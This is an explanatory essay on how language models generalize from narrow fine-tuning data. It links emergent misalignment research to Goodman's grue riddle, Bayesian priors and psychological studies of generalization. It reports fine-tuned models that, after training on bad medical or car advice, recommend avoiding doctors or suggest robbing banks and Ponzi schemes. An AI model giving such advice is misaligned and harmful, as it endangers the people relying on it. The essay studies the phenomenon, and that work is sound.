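# Which generalization does a model draw from narrow fine-tuning data?

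## What lessons can a model draw from a narrow set of examples?

Developers fine-tune a trained AI model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to give it a particular skill or manner. Often all the examples come from one topic, task or format, so they don't determine how the model should behave elsewhere. For example, three hundred wrong answers to medical questions are as consistent with a rule of giving bad advice on any subject as with one limited to medicine. How the model answers a question about cars depends on how it has generalized. The problem is older than neural networks. Philosophers have long asked why only some regularities support predictions about new cases, and psychologists have measured how far people extend a word or a rule from a handful of examples.

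### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when its predictions are inaccurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and produces a "base model". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum argument or a political speech well requires some model of the person writing or speaking. A base model can therefore continue text in the manner of many kinds of speaker.

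Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers lay out text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and adjust the weights until the assistant's turns come out as they want. In supervised fine-tuning, the method behind most of the experiments on narrow data, they supply both halves of the exchange, a prompt and a finished response, and training makes that response more probable after that prompt. (Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, rewards or penalizes responses that the model itself has produced.)

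The score that training tries to lower, the loss, usually covers the response alone. For a prompt P and a response made of tokens r₁ to r_T, it is

loss = −[log p(r₁ | P) + log p(r₂ | P, r₁) + … + log p(r_T | P, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)]

averaged over all the response tokens in the data. The prompt appears only to the right of the bar, as something given. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains the reason: an assistant should learn to answer questions, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats effort spent on predicting the user's words as wasted. The convention is not beyond dispute. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response, and the conventional setting rarely gave the best one. But it is the usual choice, and it has a consequence for narrow data.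 The loss contains no term for what the model would answer to a question outside the set. Nor does it reward the model for registering that every question in the set happens to be medical.

### One data set, several lessons

Suppose a developer takes an assistant that gives sound advice and fine-tunes it on 300 medical questions, each paired with a confident wrong answer. In one pair, a user reports chest pain when climbing stairs, and the answer blames poor fitness and advises against seeing a doctor. Real data sets contain similar pairs. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from its training data, in which a heavy methamphetamine user asks how to prepare for withdrawal, and the response calls the symptoms mild and medical advice unnecessary.

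After the training, a user writes that the brake pedal in their car has gone soft and asks whether it is safe to drive to work. The answer the training set supports depends on which hypothesis we draw from it, meaning a rule that fits the training examples and also determines what to do in cases they don't cover. There are at least five such rules.

| Hypothesis | Prediction for the brake question |
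|---|---|
| Repeat these answers | Sound advice, as before the fine-tuning; a new medical question gets a sound answer too |
| Err on these topics (chest pain, withdrawal and whatever else the 300 questions cover) | Sound advice |
| Err on all medical questions | Sound advice |
| Give bad advice on anything | Bad advice: soft pedals are normal, drive on |
| Be a malicious or careless speaker | Bad advice from a malicious speaker; from a careless one, a hasty answer that may be right by luck |

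The brake question cannot distinguish all five lessons. A medical question on a topic missing from the set would separate "err on these topics" from "err on all medical questions". A prompt that asks for no advice, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, is needed to separate general bad advice from a malicious speaker. Marks and colleagues note that wrong medical answers also make a sarcastic speaker more plausible.

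Models do sometimes learn the broad hypotheses. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When the model was then asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

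Other kinds of data besides bad advice also fit several hypotheses. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a small example. A learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to name another valid string. One learner offers "3,4 -> 5", having read the example as counting. Another offers "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. Both hypotheses fit the data perfectly. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to favour one fitting solution over another.

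Generalization from narrow examples ranges from literal to broad. In literal generalization, the trained behaviour stays confined to the kind of prompt in the training set. In broad generalization, the behaviour, or a trait it suggests, appears on prompts unlike those in the set. "Repeat these answers" is at the literal extreme, and "be a malicious speaker" is near the broad one. "Err on all medical questions" is harder to place because it extends well past the 300 examples but doesn't affect answers on other subjects, such as cars. Most experiments separate literal from broad generalization by domain. Prompts of the kind in the training set count as in-domain and all others as out-of-domain, so a model that errs only on medicine is classed as literal.

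A trained model need not generalize in only one way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice that answered 168 out-of-domain prompts eight times each. Of the 1,344 answers, 360 (26.8%) were misaligned. Models trained on bad financial and bad sports advice gave misaligned answers 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Most answers were what a model would give if it had learned only to give bad advice on its training topic.

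However, different patterns of answers can produce the same overall rate, and distinguishing them requires the rate for each prompt. The 360 bad answers could come from 45 prompts that drew a bad answer every time, which would suggest a rule that applies only to some topics. They could equally come from all 168 prompts at about two bad answers in eight, which looks more like a model switching between two ways of speaking.

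### Prior and likelihood

Bayes' rule gives a compact way to describe how a learner should choose among hypotheses that fit. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, which is how plausible the hypothesis is before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, which is how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, which is how plausible the hypothesis is after seeing the data. P(d) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we compare two of them, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

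Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, "err on all medical questions" and "give bad advice on anything", with prior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, or odds of three to one. Both rules predict a bad answer to a medical question, so suppose each assigns a probability of 0.9 to every answer in the training set. (Real answers run to many tokens and have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The likelihood of all 300 answers is then 0.9^300 under both rules. Because the likelihoods are equal, the posterior odds are still three to one, and another thousand medical examples would not change them. A learner that began with odds of one to three would also end with the odds it started with, and would give bad advice about brakes.

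In this scheme, an example helps to choose between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities. The 300 medical questions can't separate the medical rule from the general rule, because both rules give the same probability to every answer. The questions do count against a hypothesis on which the speaker errs only half the time. That hypothesis gives each bad answer a probability of 0.5, while the two rules give it 0.9, so each example lowers its odds against either rule by a factor of 1.8, and ten examples lower them by a factor of more than 350. A single sound answer about brakes would separate the two rules. The medical rule gives that answer a probability of 0.95 and the general rule 0.1, so adding it to the training set would raise the odds in favor of the medical rule from 3 to 1 to 28.5 to 1.

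The equality assumes that the learner takes the questions as given and models only the probability of the answers, as the usual fine-tuning loss does. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) says of its own training that computing the loss only on responses improves the mapping from instruction to answer and does not train the model on the distribution of inputs. A learner that did treat the choice of questions as evidence could favour the medical rule more with each example, an effect psychologists call the size principle.

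Real data also rarely fits every hypothesis quite equally well, because wrong answers differ in style. Some of the wrong advice that Wang and colleagues generated was cartoonish, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, and some was technical and hard to notice. The cartoonish advice is more likely to come from a joker, and the models trained on it gave more satirical or absurd answers than the models trained on subtle errors.

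None of this assumes that a network carries out the calculation. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish using Bayes' rule to specify the ideal solution to an inference problem, given certain biases, from using it to describe the steps a learner goes through. A quite different mechanism may approximate the same solution, so behaviour that matches the rule supports the first use but does not establish the second. For a language model, then, "prior" is shorthand for whatever makes one behaviour that fits the examples more likely than another before fine-tuning begins. The model need not store a list of hypotheses with probabilities attached.

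### How researchers measure the spread

To find out which lesson a model has drawn, researchers test it on held-out prompts, which were absent from the training set, and measure how often its answers show the trait in each domain. Mukherjee and colleagues, for instance, took models trained on bad medical advice and tested them on 256 held-out medical prompts and on out-of-domain sets that included 396 prompts about do-it-yourself jobs and 144 about cooking. A high rate on the medical prompts with a rate near zero on the do-it-yourself prompts indicates literal generalization, while high rates on both indicate that the lesson has spread beyond medicine.

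Thousands of free-form answers are too many to read, so a second language model acts as judge. In the most common protocol, it gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment (roughly, freedom from harmful intent and advice) and one for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses the bad-medical-advice data, counts an answer as misaligned if alignment is below 30 and coherence is above 50. The coherence threshold is needed because fine-tuning can damage a model, and the judge may give garbled text a low alignment score even if it expresses no harmful trait. Mukherjee and colleagues instead label such answers "degenerate" and discard any evaluation in which a quarter or more of the answers get that label. Wang and colleagues replace each incoherent answer with a new one, and also read a sample of high-scoring answers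 themselves before they call a model misaligned. Their rubric counts satirical answers as incoherent, which removes from the main score some of the evidence that a model has become sarcastic.

The choice of questions affects the measured rate of misalignment at least as much as the choice of judge. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the first study of models fine-tuned on insecure code found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a wider set of 48. Rates from different question sets are therefore not comparable.

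Some test questions may also fall inside the training domain. One standard question, for example, is from someone who wants to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice will probably answer it badly even if it hasn't generalized at all. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore adds a third condition, that the answer must fall outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. Similarly, about 23% of the 44 questions in Wang and colleagues' main test concern health, so a model that had learned only to answer medical questions wrongly could score above zero if the judge found its advice harmful enough.

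Low rates of misaligned answers call for particular caution. In *Position* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent cases, or 5.9%. The rate was 4.5% with scatological preferences. *Position* takes this as a sign that emergent misalignment can arise without malicious data. Another possibility is that almost any fine-tuning disrupts a model enough to produce a few such answers. Either way, a 5% rate after training on bad medical advice is weak evidence that the misalignment came from the advice being bad, unless a model trained on good medical advice has a clearly lower rate.

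The judge's scores are coarse, too. Nadaf found that the judge in those experiments used only about ten distinct alignment values, so a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often it gave one particular score. *Semantic Containment* addresses this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Researchers can also avoid using a judge at test time by fixing a good and a bad answer to the same question in advance, then measuring how far fine-tuning has shifted the model's probabilities from the good answer toward the bad one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* applied such a measure to the model with the 26.8% rate and found a shift toward the bad answer in nine of ten validation pairs. Ten pairs are few, and that same model had written the answers. Still, the measure can detect a shift on questions where the model usually gives the good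 answer, which a count of bad answers would mostly miss.

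## Why do we project "green" and not "grue"?

The 300 medical answers fit both the medical rule and the general rule, so the choice between them depended on the learner's prior. We therefore need to know what makes one prior more reasonable than another. Philosophers usually discuss this through an example about emeralds, which Nelson Goodman (1983) used in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* to pose a "new riddle of induction".

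### Two predictions from the same emeralds

The old riddle of induction comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that a past regularity never guarantees its own continuation. Bread has always nourished us, but it doesn't follow that the next loaf will. In Hume's account, when people have often seen one kind of event follow another, they form a habit of expecting the second after the first. Critics objected that habit explains why we make a prediction but doesn't justify it. Goodman took Hume's side. He argued that we justify a deduction by showing that it obeys the rules of logic, and justify those rules by showing that they agree with the deductions we accept. If the same is true of induction, we don't have to prove that the future will resemble the past, but we still have to define the difference between valid and invalid predictions.

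Hume's definition was too loose, because some regularities create expectations and others don't. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman wrote. At one point in a lecture, every word his audience had heard so far came before the lecture's final sentence, but that gave them no reason to expect that every later word would too. One piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, while one man in a room who is a third son isn't evidence that the other men there are third sons.

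A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date t, such as 1 January 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. No stone has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald examined in 2030 stays grue after t, while an emerald first examined in 2041 is grue only if it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, because it was examined before t. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit every observation equally well, but they contradict each other about any emerald not examined before t. Examining a million more emeralds before t would not help us choose between them. Yet we expect emeralds first examined after t to be green. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances support applying it to new cases. The riddle is to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

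Assuming that nature is uniform does not settle whether to project "green" or "grue", because emeralds that stay grue are as uniform in grueness as emeralds that stay green are in colour. Someone who has set aside Hume's doubts about induction still has to decide which uniformity to expect.

### The symmetry between the two vocabularies

Most people first object that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman's reply uses a companion word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t.

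| | Green things | Blue things |
|---|---|---|
| Someone examines them before t | grue | bleen |
| Nobody examines them before t | bleen | grue |

We read the table from the colours to the new words, but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words could read it in the other direction. They would define a green thing as one that is grue if someone examines it before t and bleen otherwise, so in their vocabulary "green" is the predicate that mentions a date.

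Norton (2004) points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns each pair of definitions into the other, word for word. Because of this symmetry, any formal property of "green" has a counterpart for "grue", and an account of induction based only on the form of sentences must support both predictions equally. This is a problem for Rudolf Carnap's tentative 1947 proposal that purely qualitative properties are projectible, because which properties count as purely qualitative depends on which words are basic in the language.

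Norton then argues that a complete symmetry would be harmless. Suppose that overnight every length and every duration doubled and every mass halved. If we leave gravity out, the laws of physics would keep their form, and the speed of light and Planck's constant would keep their values. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz would now reflect light at 275 terahertz, which is infrared. But every clock would also run at half speed, so the reading would still be 550, and no measurement could reveal the change. It is more sensible to treat "emeralds are still green" and "emeralds have turned infrared" as descriptions of one world in two notations, so we have no reason to choose between them when explaining induction.

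Ordinary emeralds are different. A prism would show whether the stones of 2041 are green or blue, so the two predictions describe different worlds. Norton says we can then appeal to facts outside the two definitions. He suggests that gems of one type generally share physical properties, including colour, but not grue-like ones. He acknowledges that we know this from earlier inductions about gems and chemistry, so Hume's problem of induction remains. But the argument does narrow the search, since whatever favours "green" has to come from outside the two definitions. The best-known answers differ on its source.

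### A record of use

Goodman attributed our preference for "green" to the history of language. People have made countless predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", even though "grue" was true of all the same emeralds. So despite their symmetrical definitions, the two words differ in what he called entrenchment, which is how often a predicate has been used in past successful predictions.

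Goodman built rules for eliminating rival hypotheses on this idea. A hypothesis is in contention if it has at least one confirmed case, no failed cases and some cases still undecided. When two such hypotheses conflict, the better entrenched one overrides the other, unless it also conflicts with one that is even better entrenched. A hypothesis in contention is projectible if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. On the last day of 2039, "all emeralds are grue" will probably still be in contention, with many confirmed cases and no failures. But it conflicts with "all emeralds are green", which is far better entrenched and so overrides it. If nothing overrides either of two rivals, both are "non-projectible", and the rules don't allow a prediction from either.

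It is unclear how to measure entrenchment. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, the philosopher of science Scorzato (2025) asks whether an experiment repeatable at home a thousand times a day should count as much as one at the CERN physics laboratory that took twenty years to prepare. Even where the count is clear, favoring the better entrenched hypothesis can mean choosing the wrong one. An old theory with many ad hoc corrections is better entrenched than a new theory that is simple and accurate, but scientists choose the new one. Goodman's partial reply was that a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from more general ones through overhypotheses (learned beliefs about which kinds of hypothesis tend to hold in a domain). This explains how new predicates can gain entrenchment, but not why scientists abandon the old theory.

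Buckner (2020) notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that a predicate's record of use, and so its entrenchment, could be a historical accident. If our ancestors had talked about grue things, the same rules would now lead us to predict blue emeralds. Goodman could accept this, because he had given up looking for a guarantee and wanted only to state accurately which predictions people treat as valid. By that standard, the corrected old theory has the more serious problem, because its rule disagrees with practice.

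### Similarity and its geometry

Willard Van Orman Quine tried to explain why words like "green" became entrenched. "A standard of similarity is in some sense innate," he wrote (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*). An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Unless it already treated some stimuli as more alike than others, it could never form a habit. By this standard, green emeralds are a natural kind because they resemble one another, but grue emeralds are not, since a green one from 2030 and a blue one from 2041 look different. Quine proposed that our sense of similarity suits the world because creatures whose similarity judgments led to better predictions left more descendants.

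However, natural selection has only operated before t. A creature that grouped things by grueness would have eaten the same fruit and fled from the same predators as one that grouped them by greenness, so success alone can't have favoured grouping by greenness. A defender can answer that eyes respond to light and not to dates. To group things by grueness, an animal would also need some way of registering the date, which would have brought it no benefit so far. This reply relies on biology, which we learned by induction. Quine would not have minded, because he was using the rest of science to explain our inductive habits and did not claim to prove them right from scratch.

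Quine's account is less convincing for the inductions of physicists than for the first inductions of animals and children. Scorzato points out that it is hard to say why "quark" should be more natural than many grue-like concepts without appealing to its use in our best theories. But we can't then use natural kinds to decide which theories to accept. A crude law with a long list of exceptions is also implausible, even if every word in it names a natural kind. As Buckner recalls, Quine expected a mature science to replace innate similarity bit by bit.

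In 1990, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors made the idea of similarity more precise by describing it geometrically. In a conceptual space, each dimension is a quality such as hue or size, each object is a point, and similar objects are close together. Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties occupy convex regions, which contain every point on the straight line between any two of their points.

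Stones can be placed in a space with two dimensions, the wavelength of the light they reflect and the date they are first examined. Suppose green covers 520 to 560 nanometres and blue 450 to 490. One grue emerald reflects 530 nanometres and is first examined a year before t. Another reflects 470 and is first examined three years after t. The point halfway between them is a stone that reflects 500 nanometres and is first examined a year after t. It is neither green nor blue, so it isn't grue, and the grue region is not convex. Green stones fill a straight band across all dates, so every point between two of them is also green.

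The symmetry comes back if we choose different dimensions. In a space with an axis running from grue to bleen, the grue things form the straight band and the green things split into two pieces. Gärdenfors's defenders can reply that the axes have to fit the similarities people perceive, which psychologists can measure. That makes the proposal a more precise version of Quine's, and it depends just as much on the space the learner starts with. Scorzato adds that convexity alone is too strong a test of projectibility, because good theories use quantities that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, for which the choice of distances is arbitrary. It is also too weak, because the crude law with its exceptions can consist entirely of convex properties.

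### The length of a description

That crude law is too complex, which suggests that we should prefer shorter hypotheses. Computer scientists measure the complexity of a hypothesis h by the number of bits in its shortest description in some language L, written K_L(h). A common prior makes P(h) proportional to 2^(−K_L(h)), so each extra bit halves the hypothesis's prior probability. "All emeralds are green before 2040 and blue afterwards" is longer than "all emeralds are green", so it gets a lower prior.

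Goodman's objection is that length depends on the language. In the grue vocabulary, the long sentence is "all emeralds are grue before 2040 and bleen afterwards". There is a limit to how much this matters, though. For any two general-purpose programming languages P and Q, there is a constant c such that

|K_P(h) − K_Q(h)| ≤ c for every hypothesis h.

To prove this, we take the shortest description of h in P and attach a program written in Q that interprets P. The result is a description of h in Q that is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter. The same construction works in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, which doesn't depend on h.

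Suppose "all emeralds are green" takes 20 bits in the ordinary vocabulary and "all emeralds are grue" takes 60, while in the grue vocabulary the lengths are reversed. A learner who uses the ordinary vocabulary starts with odds of 2^40 to one, about a trillion to one, in favour of green, and a learner who uses the grue vocabulary starts with the same odds in favour of grue. Emeralds examined before t don't change either learner's odds.

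Emeralds found after t can distinguish the two hypotheses. If each hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.9 to the colour it predicts and 0.1 to the other, to allow for mistakes, each new green emerald multiplies the odds in favour of green by nine. With a constant of 40 bits, the learner with the grue vocabulary still favours grue by about four to one after twelve green emeralds. The thirteenth moves the odds to a little over two to one for green. With no emeralds from after t, the constant alone determines which hypothesis the learner favours.

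An argument from complexity theory is that grue is a problem of small examples and matters less as learning problems grow. The hypotheses a learner needs for large problems can run to millions of bits, while a change of vocabulary adds only a fixed number of bits for definitions, provided the language lets us define a word once and reuse it. Forty bits of definitions would add only 0.004% to a million-bit hypothesis. Languages differ more seriously when one can express things that the other can't. For example, a language whose formulas can nest only two levels deep may need exponentially longer descriptions than one with no such limit.

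This is right about the ratio of two description lengths, but the prior depends on their difference. If two hypotheses are each a million bits long and differ only as "green" and "grue" do, one can still have a trillion times the prior probability of the other, and which one is more probable depends on the vocabulary. Only examples on which the hypotheses disagree can make the two learners agree, and there are no such examples before t, however large the problem is.

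There is a theorem that partly justifies the preference for short hypotheses, and its conditions show why it does not settle the riddle. Leslie Valiant showed in 1984 how many examples a learner needs when the true rule belongs to a known finite set H. If the examples come at random from some distribution, then

m = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every rule in H that fits them all is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of further cases. The idea is that a bad rule is unlikely to fit many random examples by luck, and a small set contains few bad rules that could. There are at most 2^20 rules of 20 bits. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a learner choosing among them needs 185 examples. For rules of 60 bits the number is 462. A less suitable vocabulary can therefore cost the learner several hundred examples.

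The guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the examples. A sample taken before t does not represent emeralds not examined before t, so a rule can meet Valiant's condition perfectly and still be wrong about all of those emeralds.

### What an instrument can measure

The size of the constant c also depends on our choice of languages. Scorzato illustrates this by taking all the assumptions of any theory, however bizarre, and introducing a symbol Ξ that equals zero exactly when they all hold. The whole theory can then be written as "Ξ = 0", and no theory is shorter, so any hypothesis can be the simplest unless something restricts the language.

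Scorzato's restriction comes from measurement. Every theory has to list some quantities that are assumed to be directly measurable. A single direct measurement gives a central value with a convex region of error around it. A thermometer reading may be 20 ± 1 degrees, but it can't be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Two formulations count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and make the same quantities measurable with the same precision. The complexity of a theory is the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation. "Ξ = 0" usually doesn't count as equivalent, because translating ordinary measurements into values of Ξ does not in general preserve their convex errors.

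Grue fails it as well. Suppose we examine an emerald at almost exactly t, with a colorimeter that shows green and a clock accurate to within a minute. In the ordinary vocabulary, the result is a single region, green at t give or take a minute. In the grue/bleen vocabulary, the stone is either grue and before t or bleen and after t, which makes two separate regions. One convex region around both would also include "grue and after t" and "bleen and before t", which both mean blue, and the colorimeter has ruled out blue.

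One objection is that someone could build an instrument that detects grue directly. Scorzato replies that we are much freer to choose our basic words than to choose what we can measure. If the instrument combined a colorimeter and a clock, its errors would split in the way just described. A less accurate instrument would be easy to build, but one that matched the ordinary instruments would have to respond to some new physical quantity. The grue theory would then need extra assumptions about that quantity, which would make it longer than the green theory.

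The reply is good if we accept current physics, and it locates the asymmetry in the world more convincingly than an appeal to the wording of definitions does. One weak point is that Scorzato calls the line between direct and derived measurements largely conventional. The account also aims only to describe which theories scientists accept, not to show that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Scorzato knows of no counterexample, but the earlier case studies the paper cites in support are all his own.

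Practical limits on what people record can have the same effect as physical ones. Scorzato's example is a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. A believer has to assume that people rarely lie, except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. The believer could shorten this assumption by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those supposed residents. But to use the new word throughout history and social science without losing accuracy, every survey would need to have asked whether people had lived in Bielefeld. Goodman was partly right, then, because past theories influence which facts people write down, and those records limit the vocabularies later theories can use.

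### Features that people would not project

Human eyes, instruments and archives all reflect human interests. A deep neural network trained on images learns its own way of grouping them, which may differ from ours. Adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network misclassify them, are evidence of this. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to notice led a network to classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

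Researchers at first attributed such errors to noise that a network had picked up from its training set. But images made to fool one network often fooled others with different designs and training data, and produced the same wrong labels. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images, whose labels look wrong to people, and the networks classified ordinary new images well. The team also removed the features that people can't recognize from a set of training images. Networks trained on the edited images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Both results suggest that the fooled networks had been using real regularities in the data.

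Buckner thinks this reopens a question that Quine seemed to have answered. Evolution may explain why our sense of similarity was useful to our ancestors, but it doesn't show that predicates we find unnatural fail to project. A network could start with a different sense of similarity and predict some things better than we do. Buckner speculates that networks' success at predicting how proteins fold depends on patterns we would find unnatural, spread across the whole molecule.

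Some features predict well but are misleading about what is in the world. Buckner calls these artifacts. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, is good evidence of where a light source is, but most of its visible properties come from the lens. Buckner also describes often cycling through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees would set off a migraine aura. The aura perfectly predicted being in that forest on a sunny day, but it wasn't a feature of the forest. One way to test whether a feature is an artifact is to intervene. Medication that removed the aura, for instance, would leave the trees unchanged. Another is to train networks of different designs on the same data and check whether they learn the same feature. Whether humans can recognize the feature is a poor test, because some birds see real differences in plumage that most people can't.

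There are two reasons not to treat these features as cases of grue. First, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone found in 2019 that people could guess, well above chance, which labels a network would give to many adversarial images that look like nonsense, so the network's similarities overlap with ours more than the panda example suggests. Second, the features in the Ilyas experiments had worked on new images, whereas before t "grue" can't succeed in any case where "green" doesn't. The features are more like the colours that only birds can see. They do resemble grue when a network is given images from a different source, because a feature that has worked on every photograph so far may fail on the new ones, and its past success can't show whether it will.

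### What a learner has to bring

All these answers imply that when several hypotheses fit the examples, something other than the examples must make the learner prefer one. They disagree about what that is, and so about what we would need to know to predict the learner's behaviour.

If Goodman is right, we need to know a learner's past predictions to predict how it will generalize. Two learners that follow the same rule can draw opposite conclusions from the same emeralds if their past predictions differ. On Quine's and Gärdenfors's accounts, we need to know the learner's similarity space. The learner extends a lesson to whatever lies close to the examples in that space, which may include cases that look unrelated to us. If learners favor the generalization with the shortest description, we need to know the language used to describe it. A neural network has no explicit language for this, but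 its design and training method make some functions easier to learn than others, which has a similar effect. On Scorzato's account, we also need to know the learner's inputs, because it can't project a distinction that no sensor or record preserves.

These sources also affect one another. An innate sense of similarity influences which words people find useful, successful use entrenches those words, and hypotheses about a property are short when the language has a short word for it. In adult humans the sources mostly agree, so every account predicts that we project "green", and the emerald example can't show which account is correct. To find out, we need learners whose history, sense of similarity and language favour different hypotheses.

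## How do people judge how far a few examples reach?

Quine explained our preference for "green" by an innate sense of which things are alike. Psychologists can measure that sense, and they can separately measure how readily people and animals extend what they learn about one thing to another. In 1987 Roger Shepard compared the two measurements across a wide variety of experiments and found much the same curve relating them each time.

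### One example and a falling curve

In a typical experiment of this kind, a pigeon learns that pecking at a light of one colour brings food, and the experimenter then records how often it pecks at lights of other colours. If we plot the pecking rates against wavelength, the curve has no regular shape, because equal steps in wavelength don't look equally large. People find violet and red fairly similar, for instance, although they are at opposite ends of the spectrum. Shepard instead plotted the rates against psychological distance, which he measured with multidimensional scaling. This statistical method arranges the stimuli as points in a space so that similar ones lie close together.

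Measured this way, generalization falls roughly exponentially with distance:

g(d) = e^(−d/σ)

Here d is the distance between the known stimulus and the new one, and σ sets how fast the curve falls. If the response halves over one unit of distance, it drops to a quarter over two units and an eighth over three. Alvarez, in *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, found that when people made up their own names for novel objects, the probability that two objects got the same name also declined exponentially as they became less similar.

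Shepard also offered a reason for the curve. Suppose a gardener finds that an unfamiliar seed sprouts at 20°C. It presumably sprouts over some range of temperatures, but the gardener doesn't know where the range begins or ends. Most of the ranges that include 20 also include 21, fewer include 25, and only the wide ones include 35. A range of width s that includes 20, and is equally likely to lie anywhere around it, includes a temperature d degrees higher with probability 1 − d/s, provided s is larger than d. Averaging over all possible widths gives

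g(d) = ∫ P(s) × (1 − d/s) ds, for s from d to infinity

where P(s) is how plausible each width is once the gardener has seen the example. Almost any choice of P(s) gives a curve that falls steeply at first and then levels off. If P(s) is proportional to s × e^(−s/σ), the result is exactly e^(−d/σ).

On this account, the curve comes from uncertainty about where a region ends, so it should appear in any learner with that uncertainty, whatever its senses are like. But the argument covers only generalization from a single example, for qualities that vary smoothly. People also learn from several examples at once, and many of their concepts are not continuous regions.

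### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum studied both complications with a guessing game. A computer program accepts only the whole numbers up to 100 that fit a simple concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". The player sees one or more accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. Eight people played, and they rated 30 test numbers for each set of examples.

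After a single example, people's ratings were fairly even, with a slight preference for numbers similar to the example, either because they shared a mathematical property with it or because they were close to it in size. Given 60, people rated 50 above 51, although 51 is nearer, and 63 above 43. Given 16, they thought 8 more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87.

The effect of four examples on people's ratings depended on whether the numbers followed a simple mathematical rule. When people saw 60, 80, 10 and 30, they rated multiples of ten near one and other numbers near zero. They did the same with powers of two after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64. When they saw 60, 52, 57 and 55, which follow no such rule, they accepted numbers close to the examples, and ratings fell below one half about two or three steps outside the range.

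Neither result follows logically from the examples. The numbers 60, 80, 10 and 30 are all even, multiples of five and no greater than 80. They also fit the rule "multiples of ten except 20 and 70", though nobody seems to have considered it. Psychologists had often explained such data with two mental systems, one for finding rules and one for comparing new items with remembered examples. Tenenbaum argued that a single Bayesian calculation produces both patterns.

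The calculation starts with 5,083 hypotheses, each a set of numbers that the program might accept. All but 33 are intervals, such as "16 to 23". The others are sets with a mathematical property, such as even numbers, primes, squares, or multiples and powers of small numbers. Tenenbaum chose these two kinds of set because both appear in earlier judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are. Half of the prior probability is split equally among the mathematical sets. The other half goes to the intervals, mostly those of moderate width. A single interval therefore starts with far less probability than "multiples of ten".

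To predict whether the program would accept a new number, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include that number. This is the same calculation as in the gardener example, except that the hypotheses now include rules as well as ranges.

### Why smaller hypotheses gain

What moves the model from vague ratings to sharp ones is its likelihood. Tenenbaum assumed that the examples come at random from the numbers the program accepts. If hypothesis h is true and contains |h| numbers, each of them has a probability of 1/|h| of being chosen as an example. For n independent examples X that all belong to h,

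P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n

A hypothesis h has zero likelihood if any example falls outside it. Among the hypotheses that fit, smaller ones have higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples (the size principle).

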